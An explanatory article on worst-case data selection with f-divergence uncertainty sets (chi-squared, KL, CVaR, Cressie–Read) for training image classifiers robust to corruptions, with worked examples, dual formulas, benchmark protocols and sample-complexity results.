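# Worst-case data selection with f-divergence uncertainty sets: robust training on corrupted images

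## Background: corrupted images and training for the worst case

Worst-case data selection is a way of training an image classifier when a small part of the training data is badly degraded, for instance by noise, blur or heavy compression. It gives extra weight to the images on which the classifier does worst, whereas ordinary training weights every image equally. An f-divergence ball limits how unequal the weights may become. The ball is the set of all distributions within a fixed statistical distance of the training data, where the distance is one of a family called f-divergences.

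The approach belongs to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a field with roots in problems such as stock control. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) applied it to corrupted images in *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization*. Their method, SharpDRO, combines worst-case data selection with a penalty on sharpness, which is how much the loss can rise when the model's parameters change slightly.

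### Training on the average

A classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Its output depends on its parameters θ, which are often millions of numbers. The parameters are fitted to a training set of n images x₁, …, xₙ, each with a class label yᵢ. The training distribution P gives each of these images probability 1/n, so drawing from P means picking a training image uniformly at random.

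The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on a single image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when the probability is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on image i. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the technical name for ordinary training, looks for the θ that minimises

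(1/n) · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ).

The problem with an average is that a small group hardly affects it. Huang and colleagues built training sets in which the severity level of the corruption follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Clean images (level 0) and level 1 each make up 36.7% of the data, level 2 makes up 18.4%, level 3 6.1%, level 4 1.5%, and level 5, the strongest, only 0.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with Gaussian noise as the corruption, their ERM classifier reached a test accuracy of 90.9% on clean images and 78.8% at level 5. The overall accuracy, weighted by the training proportions of the six levels, is about 89.0%. If the classifier got every level-5 image wrong, that figure would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point. Raising level-5 accuracy to match clean accuracy would add less than 0.04 points, roughly the same as raising clean accuracy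 by a tenth of a point.

Loss has no upper limit, unlike accuracy, so a rare group can affect the average loss slightly more than the average accuracy. If the level-5 images had ten times the loss of the other images, they would raise the average loss by only 2.7%.

The gap remains even when noisy images make up a larger share of the training set. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with Gaussian noise on 10% of the training images and half of the test images. Test accuracy was 48.9% overall but 43.0% on the noisy half, which implies about 55% on the clean half. Rarity may not explain all of that difference, because noise destroys information, and a classifier trained on equal numbers of clean and noisy images would probably still do worse on the noisy ones. Reweighting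 can at best recover the part of the gap that comes from noisy images having so little weight in training.

### The corruption benchmarks

Most work on degraded images uses two test sets from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The larger one, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of algorithmically generated corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severity levels, for 75 corruptions in all. CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for CIFAR-10. The corruptions fall into four groups, and each group has one extra validation type for tuning a method before the final test.

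| Group | Test corruptions | Validation corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Many of these corruptions imitate flaws that occur in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise can result from bit errors. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within a severity level, for example by giving each image its own fog pattern.

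Scoring on ImageNet-C starts from the top-1 error, the share of images for which the class with the highest probability is wrong. Let E(s, c) be a classifier's error on corruption c at severity level s. The Corruption Error is then

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet],

where AlexNet is an early deep network that serves as the yardstick. Dividing by its errors makes easy and hard corruptions comparable, since fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does. The mean over the 15 types is the mean Corruption Error, or mCE, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a later and much better network, scores 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version that first subtracts each network's error on clean images, and there ResNet-50 scores 105.0. It makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images than AlexNet, but corruption costs it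 slightly more accuracy. They concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness was progress in accuracy generally.

The Corruption Error weights the five levels equally, but level 5 makes up only 0.3% of the Poisson mixture of Huang and colleagues. A model trained on this mixture can therefore do very well on average over its training data and still score poorly on the Corruption Error.

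The protocol's central rule is that models should not train on the test corruptions, and anyone who does train on them should say so. Models may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with the usual cropping and mirroring. Networks tend to learn the specific corruptions they train on and little else, so a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs.

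Huang and colleagues add Gaussian noise or JPEG compression to the training data, then test on the same kind of corruption, one level at a time. Their experiments test whether a classifier can learn from a few severely corrupted examples, while the ImageNet-C protocol measures how well a classifier handles corruptions that were absent from its training data. A good result on one therefore does not establish a good result on the other.

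Some later papers score the benchmark differently. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) reports plain accuracy on all 15 types at level 5 only, while *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression, so the ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to models trained on them. This matters less for networks trained from scratch on clean ImageNet or CIFAR-10 images, because their training data does not contain the test corruptions.

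### The minimum over models of a maximum over distributions

DRO replaces the average over P with the worst average over a whole set of distributions. Call that uncertainty set 𝒰. The problem is

minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where E_Q means the average when images come from Q. One can read this as a game. The modeller chooses θ, and an adversary, who knows θ, answers with the distribution in 𝒰 that makes the average loss largest. No real opponent need exist; Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, call the inner maximum "nature's subproblem". If 𝒰 contains only P, the adversary has no choice and DRO reduces to ERM.

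Worst-case training is attractive because it guarantees that the expected loss at test time will not exceed the worst-case value if the test distribution lies in 𝒰. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, acknowledge that their robust models give up some average performance in exchange for lower losses on hard inputs. The formulation also does not guarantee a better result than ERM under a shift that is not the worst case. Finally, the guarantee concerns the distribution that generated the data, whereas training uses a finite sample of it, so a low worst-case loss on the training images does not by itself ensure a low loss on new ones.

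The choice of 𝒰 determines what the adversary can do. Every distribution Q in the f-divergence ball puts all its probability on the training images, so the adversary can only reweight them. It can make one noisy photograph of a frog count as much as four ordinary images, which reduces the weight of the rest, but it cannot add noise to a clean photograph. Other sets, such as the Wasserstein balls that Duchi and Namkoong contrast with their own sets, also contain distributions over images outside the training set, so the adversary can in effect alter pixels.

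### f-divergences and the ball

An f-divergence measures how far a distribution Q departs from P by looking at the ratio between them. On a training set the ratio is simple. If Q gives image i the share qᵢ, then dQ/dP at that image is wᵢ = qᵢ/(1/n) = n·qᵢ, the factor by which Q multiplies the image's ordinary share. Because the shares add up to 1, the weights average 1. The f-divergence is the average over P of a function of this ratio:

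D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(dQ/dP)] = (1/n) · (f(w₁) + … + f(wₙ)).

The function f, called the generator, must be convex and satisfy f(1) = 0, so an image that keeps its ordinary share contributes nothing to the divergence. Because f is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of f(wᵢ) is at least f of the average weight. The average weight is 1 and f(1) = 0, so the divergence is never negative.

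A small case shows the arithmetic. Take four images with losses 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2. Their plain average is 1.0. Now let Q give the first three a share of 0.2 each and the fourth a share of 0.4. The weights are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, and the average loss under Q rises to 1.44. How far Q has moved from P depends on the generator:

| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
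| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t log t − t + 1 | 0.054 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0.12 |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(t − 1) | 0.15 |

The total variation figure has a direct reading: Q moved 15% of the total probability from three images onto the fourth.

The f-divergence ball of radius ρ is the set of all distributions Q on the training images with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. With any of the three generators above, a ball of radius zero contains only P. A larger radius lets the adversary choose from at least as many distributions, so the worst-case loss cannot fall. For KL and chi-squared, the restriction to training images is automatic, because the divergence is infinite if Q gives probability to anything else. Total variation stays finite in that case, so the definition must include the restriction.

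The same radius can define different uncertainty sets under different generators. The Q in the example lies inside a KL ball of radius 0.1 but outside a chi-squared ball of the same radius. Even for one divergence, the radius depends on convention. Duchi and Namkoong put a factor of ½ in front of the chi-squared generator, which halves the radius of any given set. They call the general problem of choosing f and ρ an important open question. As a practical substitute, they suggest splitting the training data into deliberately dissimilar validation sets and checking which choice performs well across them.

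### From uncertain probabilities to uncertain images

Before f-divergences were used in optimisation, Imre Csiszár in 1963 and, independently, S. M. Ali and S. D. Silvey in 1966 studied them as a general class of measures of the difference between two distributions. DRO developed separately, and Kuhn and colleagues credit its origin to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early research mostly defined the uncertainty set by such moments. But very different distributions can share the same moments, so the sets always included implausible ones, however much data was available.

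In *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013) instead used f-divergences to build the set around the observed data. They studied problems in fields like inventory control and finance, where a decision depends on probabilities that can only be estimated from past frequencies. An f-divergence ball around those frequencies serves as a confidence set for the true probabilities. They also showed that the resulting worst-case version of a linear problem remains tractable for most commonly used generators.

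Statistical theory supplies a radius for the uncertainty set. For m possible outcomes and n observations, *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives it as f″(1)/(2n) times a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With six outcomes, the KL generator and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.0055 for 1,000 observations and about 0.0001 for 50,000.

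A radius of this kind shrinks because it guards against sampling error, which more data reduces. Duchi and Namkoong hold ρ fixed because the distribution at test time may differ from the one that produced the training data, and collecting more of the same data doesn't remove that difference. The fixed radius is the right choice for corrupted images. In the Poisson mixture, level 5 keeps its 0.3% share however many images one collects, but a camera in bad conditions may produce almost only level 5 images.

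Huang and colleagues adopted this framework and called the search for the worst distribution in the ball "worst-case data selection". Here, "selection" means giving the bad images more weight rather than training on them alone. The version of SharpDRO that works without severity labels computes a score for each image and divides it by the mean score to get a weight, so the weights average 1. An image with weight 0.2 has a fifth of its ordinary influence on training. The algorithm recomputes the weights as the model changes, so an image with little weight at one step can have more at the next.

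## Theory: how the worst-case weights follow from the losses

At any one step of training the parameters θ hold still, so every image has a definite loss. The adversary has only the weights w₁, …, wₙ left to choose, and its problem is to

maximise (1/n) · (w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ)

under three conditions: no weight is negative, the weights average 1, and (1/n) · (f(w₁) + … + f(wₙ)) is at most ρ. Pixels and class labels enter only through the losses. If a clean photograph and a noisy one have the same loss, the adversary has no reason to prefer either.

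An example with ten images shows how the solution behaves. Seven are clean and have a loss of 0.1 each, two are mildly corrupted and have a loss of 0.5 each, and one is severely corrupted and has a loss of 2.0. The mean loss is 0.37, the variance is 0.320, and the standard deviation is 0.566.

### From the Lagrangian to the dual formula

The standard tool for a problem of this kind is a Lagrangian, which replaces each constraint with a price for breaking it. Let λ ≥ 0 be the price of divergence and η the price attached to the condition that the weights average 1. The Lagrangian is

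(1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ · [ρ − (1/n) Σ f(wᵢ)] + η · [1 − (1/n) Σ wᵢ],

and collecting the terms that belong to each image gives

λρ + η + (1/n) Σ [wᵢ(ℓᵢ − η) − λf(wᵢ)].

No term in the last sum involves more than one weight. Once λ and η have values, the adversary can therefore choose each weight separately. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives the weight rule

f′(wᵢ) = (ℓᵢ − η)/λ.

If the loss is so low that no positive weight satisfies this equation, the weight is zero. Because f is convex, f′ never decreases, so an image with a higher loss never gets a smaller weight than one with a lower loss.

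It remains to find λ and η. The largest value of ws − f(w) over all weights w is a function of s called the conjugate of f and written f*(s). Putting it into the Lagrangian removes the weights altogether:

worst-case loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 and η of λρ + η + (1/n) Σ λf*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ).

This is the dual formula, which Duchi and Namkoong give as their Proposition 1 and credit to Alexander Shapiro. It reduces a search over n weights to a search over two numbers. It also turns the minimum over θ of a maximum over weights into a single minimisation over θ, λ and η. If the loss is convex in θ, the combined problem is convex too. Deep networks' losses are not convex in θ, but the search over λ and η with θ held fixed is still convex.

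The number η acts as a baseline for the losses. For the smooth generators below, f′(1) = 0, so an image whose loss equals η keeps its ordinary weight of 1, while images with higher losses gain weight and those with lower losses lose it. The number λ controls how strongly the weights depend on the losses, with a larger λ keeping the weights closer to 1. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) prove in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the worst-case loss is a concave, increasing function of the radius, and that λ is its slope wherever the slope exists. Enlarging a small ball therefore raises the worst-case loss more than enlarging a big one by the same amount.

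The weights affect training through the gradient, which determines how the parameters move. Duchi and Namkoong note that the gradient of the worst-case loss is the weighted average (1/n) Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ, provided the optimal weights are unique. One can therefore compute the weights, treat them as constants and take an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss.

### Linear weights from chi-squared, exponential weights from KL

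Take first the chi-squared generator in Duchi and Namkoong's halved form, f(t) = ½(t − 1)². Its derivative is t − 1, so the weight rule becomes

wᵢ = 1 + (ℓᵢ − η)/λ, or zero if that is negative.

An example's weight is zero if its loss is at most η − λ, and increases linearly with the loss above that. If no weight is zero, η equals the mean loss because the weights must average 1, and λ equals the standard deviation of the losses divided by √(2ρ) because of the divergence condition.

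For the ten images and ρ = 0.5, this gives η = 0.37 and λ = 0.566. The clean images get a weight of 0.52, the mildly corrupted ones 1.23 and the severely corrupted one 3.88. The worst-case loss is 0.94, two and a half times the mean. The threshold is about −0.20, below every loss, so every image keeps a positive weight. At a radius of about 2.2, the weight of the clean images reaches zero. From a radius of 4.5 upward, the severely corrupted image has all the weight and the worst-case loss stays at 2.0.

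The KL generator t log t − t + 1 has derivative log t. The weight rule then gives exponential weights:

wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / [the average of exp(ℓⱼ/λ) over all images].

With KL, λ is often called the temperature. The severe image gets about 40% of the total weight at temperature 1 and about 80% at temperature 0.5. At any positive temperature, every image keeps some weight. The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their losses, so at temperature 1 each extra unit of loss multiplies the weight by about 2.7, whereas with chi-squared it adds a fixed amount. KL therefore responds much more strongly to a single extreme loss, whether it comes from a useful hard example or an outlier.

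Temperature 1 corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.32 in this example, and the worst-case loss is 0.93, almost the same as in the chi-squared case. But chi-squared raises the weight of the mildly corrupted images to 1.23, whereas KL lowers it to 0.89 because their loss of 0.5 is below the KL baseline η of 0.61.

### CVaR as an f-divergence ball

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. With α = 0.2 and ten images, it is the average of the two largest losses, (2.0 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. Those two images each get a weight of 1/α = 5, and the other eight get zero. The two mildly corrupted images tie at a loss of 0.5, so the adversary can give the second weight of 5 to either one or split it between them.

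CVaR also comes from an f-divergence ball. Duchi and Namkoong construct it with the generator f(t) = 0 for t between 0 and 1/α, and f(t) = ∞ for any larger t. This generator is convex and f(1) = 0, as the definition requires. Weights up to 1/α add nothing to the divergence and any larger weight makes it infinite, so every finite radius ρ gives the same ball, and α determines its size instead. Unless α = 1, even a ball of radius zero contains more than the training distribution.

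The weights follow from the same Lagrangian. Below the cap, an image contributes wᵢ(ℓᵢ − η), which is largest at the cap if the loss exceeds η and at zero if the loss is smaller. The dual formula becomes

CVaR = minimum over η of η + (1/α) · (1/n) Σ max(ℓᵢ − η, 0).

For the ten images, η = 0.5 gives the correct value, 0.5 + 5 × 0.15 = 1.25. If αn is not a whole number, the adversary gives the maximum weight to the ⌊αn⌋ images with the highest losses and the remaining weight to the next image. With α = 0.25, the severe image and one mild image get a weight of 4, the other mild image gets 2, and CVaR is 1.1. Some papers, including the one by Gotoh and colleagues, use α for the fraction left out, so their CVaR at 0.8 is the CVaR at 0.2 above.

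| Rule | Clean (7 images) | Mild (2) | Severe (1) | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.23 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| KL, temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 4.01 | 0.93 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2, tie split evenly | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 |

The higher value for CVaR results from the choice of α, just as the other values depend on ρ and the temperature, so it does not mean that CVaR is a harsher rule in general.

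### One family for all three rules

The Cressie–Read family of divergences connects these cases through a single number k. Its generator is

fₖ(t) = (tᵏ − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

Setting k = 2 gives the halved chi-squared generator, and the limit as k approaches 1 is KL. The weight rule for k > 1 is

wᵢ = [1 + (k − 1)(ℓᵢ − η)/λ]^(1/(k − 1)), or zero if the bracket is negative.

The power 1/(k − 1) determines how the weight grows with the excess loss, meaning the loss minus the threshold. The weight grows with the square of the excess when k = 1.5, linearly when k = 2, and with the cube root when k = 4. As k increases, the weights above the threshold approach the equal weights of the CVaR rule.

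A Cressie–Read ball requires the average of wᵢᵏ to be at most 1 + k(k − 1)ρ. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) uses this description for finite samples. For chi-squared (k = 2) at ρ = 0.5, the average squared weight can be at most 2. A larger k penalises large weights more heavily and shrinks the ball for a given ρ.

Duchi and Namkoong also simplify the dual formula for this family by eliminating λ. With k* = k/(k − 1) and cₖ = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k), the worst-case loss is

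minimum over η of η + cₖ · [(1/n) Σ max(ℓᵢ − η, 0)^k*]^(1/k*).

Here η is the threshold below which images get no weight, not the baseline at which they keep a weight of 1. As k grows, with the radius enlarged so that cₖ tends to 1/α, the formula becomes the CVaR formula. As k approaches 1, k* becomes large and the highest losses dominate. In an infinite population, the KL worst case is infinite unless the average of exp(ℓ/λ) is finite for some λ. This average is always finite on a finite training set.

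### Small balls: the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

When the radius ρ is small, the worst-case weights depend on a smooth generator f approximately only through f″(1). If f(1) = f′(1) = 0 and f″(1) > 0, as for KL and chi-squared, then f(t) is approximately ½f″(1)(t − 1)² near t = 1. Let the worst-case weights be wᵢ = 1 + uᵢ, where the uᵢ average zero. The divergence constraint then requires the average of uᵢ² to be at most approximately 2ρ/f″(1), and the worst-case loss exceeds the mean loss by the average of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − mean).

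By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average cannot exceed the root mean square of the uᵢ times the standard deviation of the losses. The bound becomes an equality when uᵢ is proportional to ℓᵢ − mean. So, to leading order,

worst-case loss ≈ mean + √(2ρ · variance / f″(1)),

wᵢ ≈ 1 + √(2ρ / (f″(1) · variance)) · (ℓᵢ − mean).

Gotoh and colleagues prove the first formula. Their printed version of the second omits f″(1), so it is correct only when f″(1) = 1, as it is for KL and the halved chi-squared generator. The unhalved generator (t − 1)² has f″(1) = 2, which reduces the multiplier of the standard deviation from √(2ρ) to √ρ. Kuhn and colleagues also use f″(1) = 2 in their expansion, which they prove for bounded losses.

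*Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) also shows, by a different argument, that a small ball of radius ρ behaves like a KL ball of radius ρ/f″(1). The reweighting of the four images with losses 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2 had an unhalved chi-squared divergence of 0.12, which predicts a KL divergence of about 0.06. The actual KL divergence was 0.054.

How small ρ must be for the formula to hold depends on the divergence. With chi-squared, the formula is exact until the lowest weight reaches zero, which happens at ρ ≈ 2.2 for the ten images. Beyond that it overestimates, and at ρ = 4.5 it gives 2.07, which is more than the largest loss. With KL, the formula is only approximate. It gives 0.450 against a true value of 0.454 at ρ = 0.01, but 0.82 against 0.93 at ρ = 0.32. It underestimates because KL penalizes large weights less than a quadratic penalty does, and the worst case puts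 a large weight on the one severely corrupted image.

*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) uses a radius of ρ/n, which shrinks as data accumulates. With enough data, the lowest weight stays positive for all parameters near the optimum, and the expansion is exact there. Duchi and Namkoong observe that every smooth f produces the same penalty on the variance of the loss in that setting. They stress that this similarity disappears when the radius stays fixed. The choice of divergence therefore matters when training for robustness to a changed mix of severity levels.

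### What kind of spread each ball penalises

Gotoh and colleagues use the small-radius calculation to compare uncertainty sets. They define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which the worst-case loss rises when the set first begins to grow, and they show that it always measures some kind of spread in the losses. Which kind depends on the set:

| Uncertainty set | Rise above the mean loss for a small set | Ten images |
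|---|---|---|
| Smooth f-divergence, f″(1) = 1 | √(2ρ) × standard deviation | 0.566 × √(2ρ) |
| Total variation, radius ρ | ρ × (largest − smallest loss) | 1.9 × ρ |
| CVaR with cap 1/α = 1 + ε | ε × (mean − smallest loss) | 0.27 × ε |
| Mixture of mean and CVaR at 0.2, share ε on CVaR | ε × (CVaR − mean) | 0.88 × ε |

The CVaR row is surprising because CVaR is designed around the worst losses, yet when α is close to 1 its sensitivity depends on how far the smallest losses lie below the mean and hardly on how large the largest ones are. At such α, the adversary can raise each weight only slightly, and it does so by taking weight from the image with the smallest loss. Mixing the ordinary mean with CVaR at a small fixed α avoids this, since any increase in ε moves weight directly to the images with the largest losses. Gotoh and colleagues recommend the mixture when high losses are the concern,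 as with severe corruption.

They also warn that reducing one kind of spread can increase another, so a model that is robust under one ball may be more fragile than the ordinary solution under a different one. To choose the radius, they suggest training with several values and plotting the mean loss against the sensitivity. They think a confidence level such as 95% is a poor substitute because it is fixed without regard to the data or the objective. Their applications include stock control but no image classifiers, so the recommendation is based on the mathematics and on much simpler models.

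### Guarantees for groups that nobody has labelled

Duchi and Namkoong show that the CVaR ball consists of exactly the distributions that could make up a share of at least α of the data. CVaR is the average loss of the worst such group, so it bounds the average loss of every group at least that large. Training does not require knowing which images belong to the group. For the ten images and α = 0.2, every group of at least two images has an average loss of at most 1.25. This bound does not apply to the severe image alone, whose loss is 2.0. Similarly, a severity level rarer than α has no guarantee of its own.

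Other f-divergence balls relate to groups less directly. Their worst-case loss equals the largest value over a set of mixtures of CVaRs at different α. Duchi and Namkoong say it is challenging to link the radius ρ precisely to the size of a protected group, so a given ρ doesn't translate into a statement such as "every group above 5% is safe".

Suppose several groups produce measurements with different means but the same amount of noise, and the task is to estimate one mean for all of them. As α falls towards zero, the CVaR solution moves from the overall average to the estimate that minimises the largest group loss, without using group labels. This result depends on the groups having equal noise. Image corruption also changes how much information each image contains, so the result does not show that a classifier would balance its severity levels in the same way.

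Their experiment with digits comes closer to image classification. They trained a linear classifier on features from a small neural network, using 60,000 digits, up to 10% of them typewritten and the rest handwritten, without labels for the type. When typewritten digits made up 10% of the training data, chi-squared DRO with ρ = 50 lowered the error on them from 2.1% to 0.61%. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points across the radii they tried. With no typewritten digits in training to reweight, the error on them hardly changed, from 17.4% to 16.8%, and on typewritten sixes it rose from 35.6% to 38.4%.

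### The statistical price of robustness

For losses between zero and a fixed maximum, Duchi and Namkoong bound how far the true worst-case loss of a model trained on a finite sample can exceed the best attainable. In a Cressie–Read ball with k > 1, this excess shrinks with the sample size at the rate

n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to a logarithmic factor.

For k ≥ 2 the error shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. With k = 1.5 halving it takes eight times as much, and with k = 1.25, 32 times. Matching lower bounds show that no method can improve the dependence on n in the hardest cases. Their proof uses a loss that is usually zero and occasionally large. A ball with small k lets the adversary put heavy weight on the rare large loss, and a sample of moderate size may contain too few examples of it, or none.

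Hard populations need not be typical, and for a fixed population Duchi and Namkoong recover the 1/√n rate for the fitted parameters under extra conditions, including a unique best θ and enough smoothness. Deep networks generally have many equivalent solutions, and cross-entropy is unbounded unless one caps it, so neither result applies to training them without further assumptions.

*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with ϕ-divergences* (Li, 2026) shows that if f(t) eventually grows faster than any multiple of t, the number of samples needed to estimate the worst-case expectation depends only on the growth of f, the radius and the desired precision, and not on the underlying distribution. KL and every Cressie–Read divergence with k > 1 meet this condition. Without that growth, some distributions require arbitrarily many samples whatever the method. This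 happens with total variation because its adversary can move a fixed share of probability onto the highest loss, however rare, and a sample that misses this loss provides no information about it.

The 0–1 loss, however, is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, so the adversary gives all errors the same weight. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate. With the halved chi-squared generator and ρ = 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes a worst-case error of 40%, and 5% becomes about 27%. Lowering the ordinary error never raises the worst-case error, so a classifier with the fewest errors on average is also optimal in the worst case.

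Aigner-Horev and Rosenberg (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, build on this reduction to prove that, for every k > 1, ERM needs as few samples as any method could, up to logarithmic factors. As ρ approaches zero, the problem becomes ordinary averaging and their bounds return to the ordinary ones, whereas Duchi and Namkoong's bound contains a factor that grows without limit. ERM here minimises the number of errors directly, which is rarely feasible for a neural network. Any advantage of DRO in accuracy must therefore come through the substitute loss, such as cross-entropy, which distinguishes between errors and also assigns a loss to correct answers.

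Futami and Fujisawa study how far the worst-case loss on training data can differ from the worst-case loss on fresh data, where the adversary chooses new weights. Their analysis uses n pairs of examples, with one coin toss per pair to decide which example goes to training and which to validation. If the trained model's predictions are independent of the tosses, the two worst-case losses are equal on average, because swapping the two halves reverses the sign of the gap. Otherwise, the expected gap is at most a sensitivity factor times √(2I), where I measures how much information the predictions contain about the tosses. The bound has no separate term for the number of weightings the adversary can choose from.

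For CVaR with losses between 0 and 1, replacing one image changes the value by at most 1/(αn), and the bound on the expected gap becomes √(2I/n)/α, which grows in proportion to 1/α. If a network memorises its training images, its predictions can reveal nearly every toss. The value of I can then approach n log 2, which pushes the bound above 1 and makes it uninformative, since the gap can't exceed 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1.

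## Theory: which distributions the ball contains

The adversary can only reweight the training images, however large the radius. Suppose the training distribution gives a blurred photograph a tiny probability p, and the adversary raises it to 1%. The photograph's weight is then 0.01/p, and it adds p·f(0.01/p) to the divergence. If p is one in a million, this contribution is about 0.08 with KL and about 50 with the halved chi-squared generator ½(t − 1)². As p approaches zero, the contribution grows without limit, slowly for KL and fast for chi-squared. A photograph outside the training set has p = 0, so giving it any positive probability makes the divergence infinite.

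In general, moving a share of probability onto new images adds that share times the limit of f(t)/t for large t to the divergence. The limit is infinite for KL, for every Cressie–Read divergence with k > 1 and for the CVaR generator. For total variation it is ½, so moving 1% of the probability would add 0.005, but the definition of the ball rules this out. Stein and de Frutos (2026), in *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics*, define all f-divergences as infinite when probability is moved onto new images.

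A photograph that differs from a training image in one pixel is a new image, so a ball around clean training photographs contains no distribution that includes blurred or noisy ones. If training crops and mirrors images at random, the support also includes the cropped and mirrored versions, but still no blurred ones. The adversary can select corrupted images only if they are already in the training data.

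### The radius each severity level needs

Suppose a severity level makes up a share π of the training data, and the adversary wants to train on that level alone. The natural choice is the distribution that gives each of its images the weight 1/π and every other image zero. With the KL generator t log t − t + 1, its divergence is

π · f(1/π) + (1 − π) · f(0) = log(1/π),

and with the halved chi-squared generator it is ½(1/π − 1). By Jensen's inequality, unequal weights within the level can only increase the divergence, so these are the smallest radii at which the ball contains any distribution confined to that level. For the Poisson mixture of Huang and colleagues they are:

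| Severity level | Share π | Weight 1/π | KL radius | Chi-squared radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.367 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 16 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 67 | 4.2 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 333 | 5.8 | 166 |

CVaR reaches level 5 only if α is at most 0.003.

Within a smaller ball, the adversary can still raise a level's share part of the way. Raising it from π to q requires a chi-squared radius of ½(q − π)²/(π(1 − π)). At ρ = 0.5, level 5 can grow from 0.3% to at most 5.8% of the total weight, compared with about 16% in a KL ball of the same radius. The adversary reaches these limits only if it uses the whole radius on level 5.

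### Every other subset of the same size

The divergence depends on how unequal the weights are, not on which images receive them. A ball that contains the distribution on level 5 alone therefore also contains the corresponding distribution on every other subset that makes up 0.3% of the training set. In a training set of 50,000 images, each such subset has 150 images, and there are roughly 10⁴⁴² such subsets. A subset might consist entirely of clean photographs of ships or of images with wrong labels.

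The adversary chooses whichever of these subsets has the highest average loss. Suppose a clear photograph of a frog is mislabelled "truck". A good classifier recognises the frog and gives "truck" a probability of perhaps 0.01, so the loss is 4.6. A correctly labelled frog almost hidden by noise has the same loss if the classifier gives "frog" a probability of 0.01. The adversary therefore treats the two images identically.

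Training can make the confusion worse. As the classifier improves, it may give the noisy frog's correct label a probability of 0.1, which lowers that image's loss to 2.3, and give the wrong label "truck" only 0.001, which raises the mislabelled image's loss to 6.9. Unless the network memorises the wrong label, worst-case selection then favours the mislabelled image. If 1% of the 50,000 labels are wrong and those 500 images have the highest losses, CVaR with α = 0.003 puts all its weight on 150 of them and none on level 5 images.

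Training on the noisy frog may help the classifier with other noisy photographs, whereas training on the mislabeled one teaches it something false. The losses at a single training step do not show this difference, so a method needs other information, such as severity labels, or an assumption about the outliers.

### DORO: leaving out the highest losses

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, proposed one such assumption after finding that DRO performed poorly and erratically on real data. They first trained a small network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Both CVaR and chi-squared DRO had lower test accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training although their losses fell steadily.

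To test whether outliers were the cause, they trained with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. DRO became accurate and stable on the remaining data. This result alone is weak evidence, since the procedure also removes hard examples with correct labels. In a more convincing test, they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned dataset, which harmed ERM only slightly but made both DRO methods much worse and unstable again.

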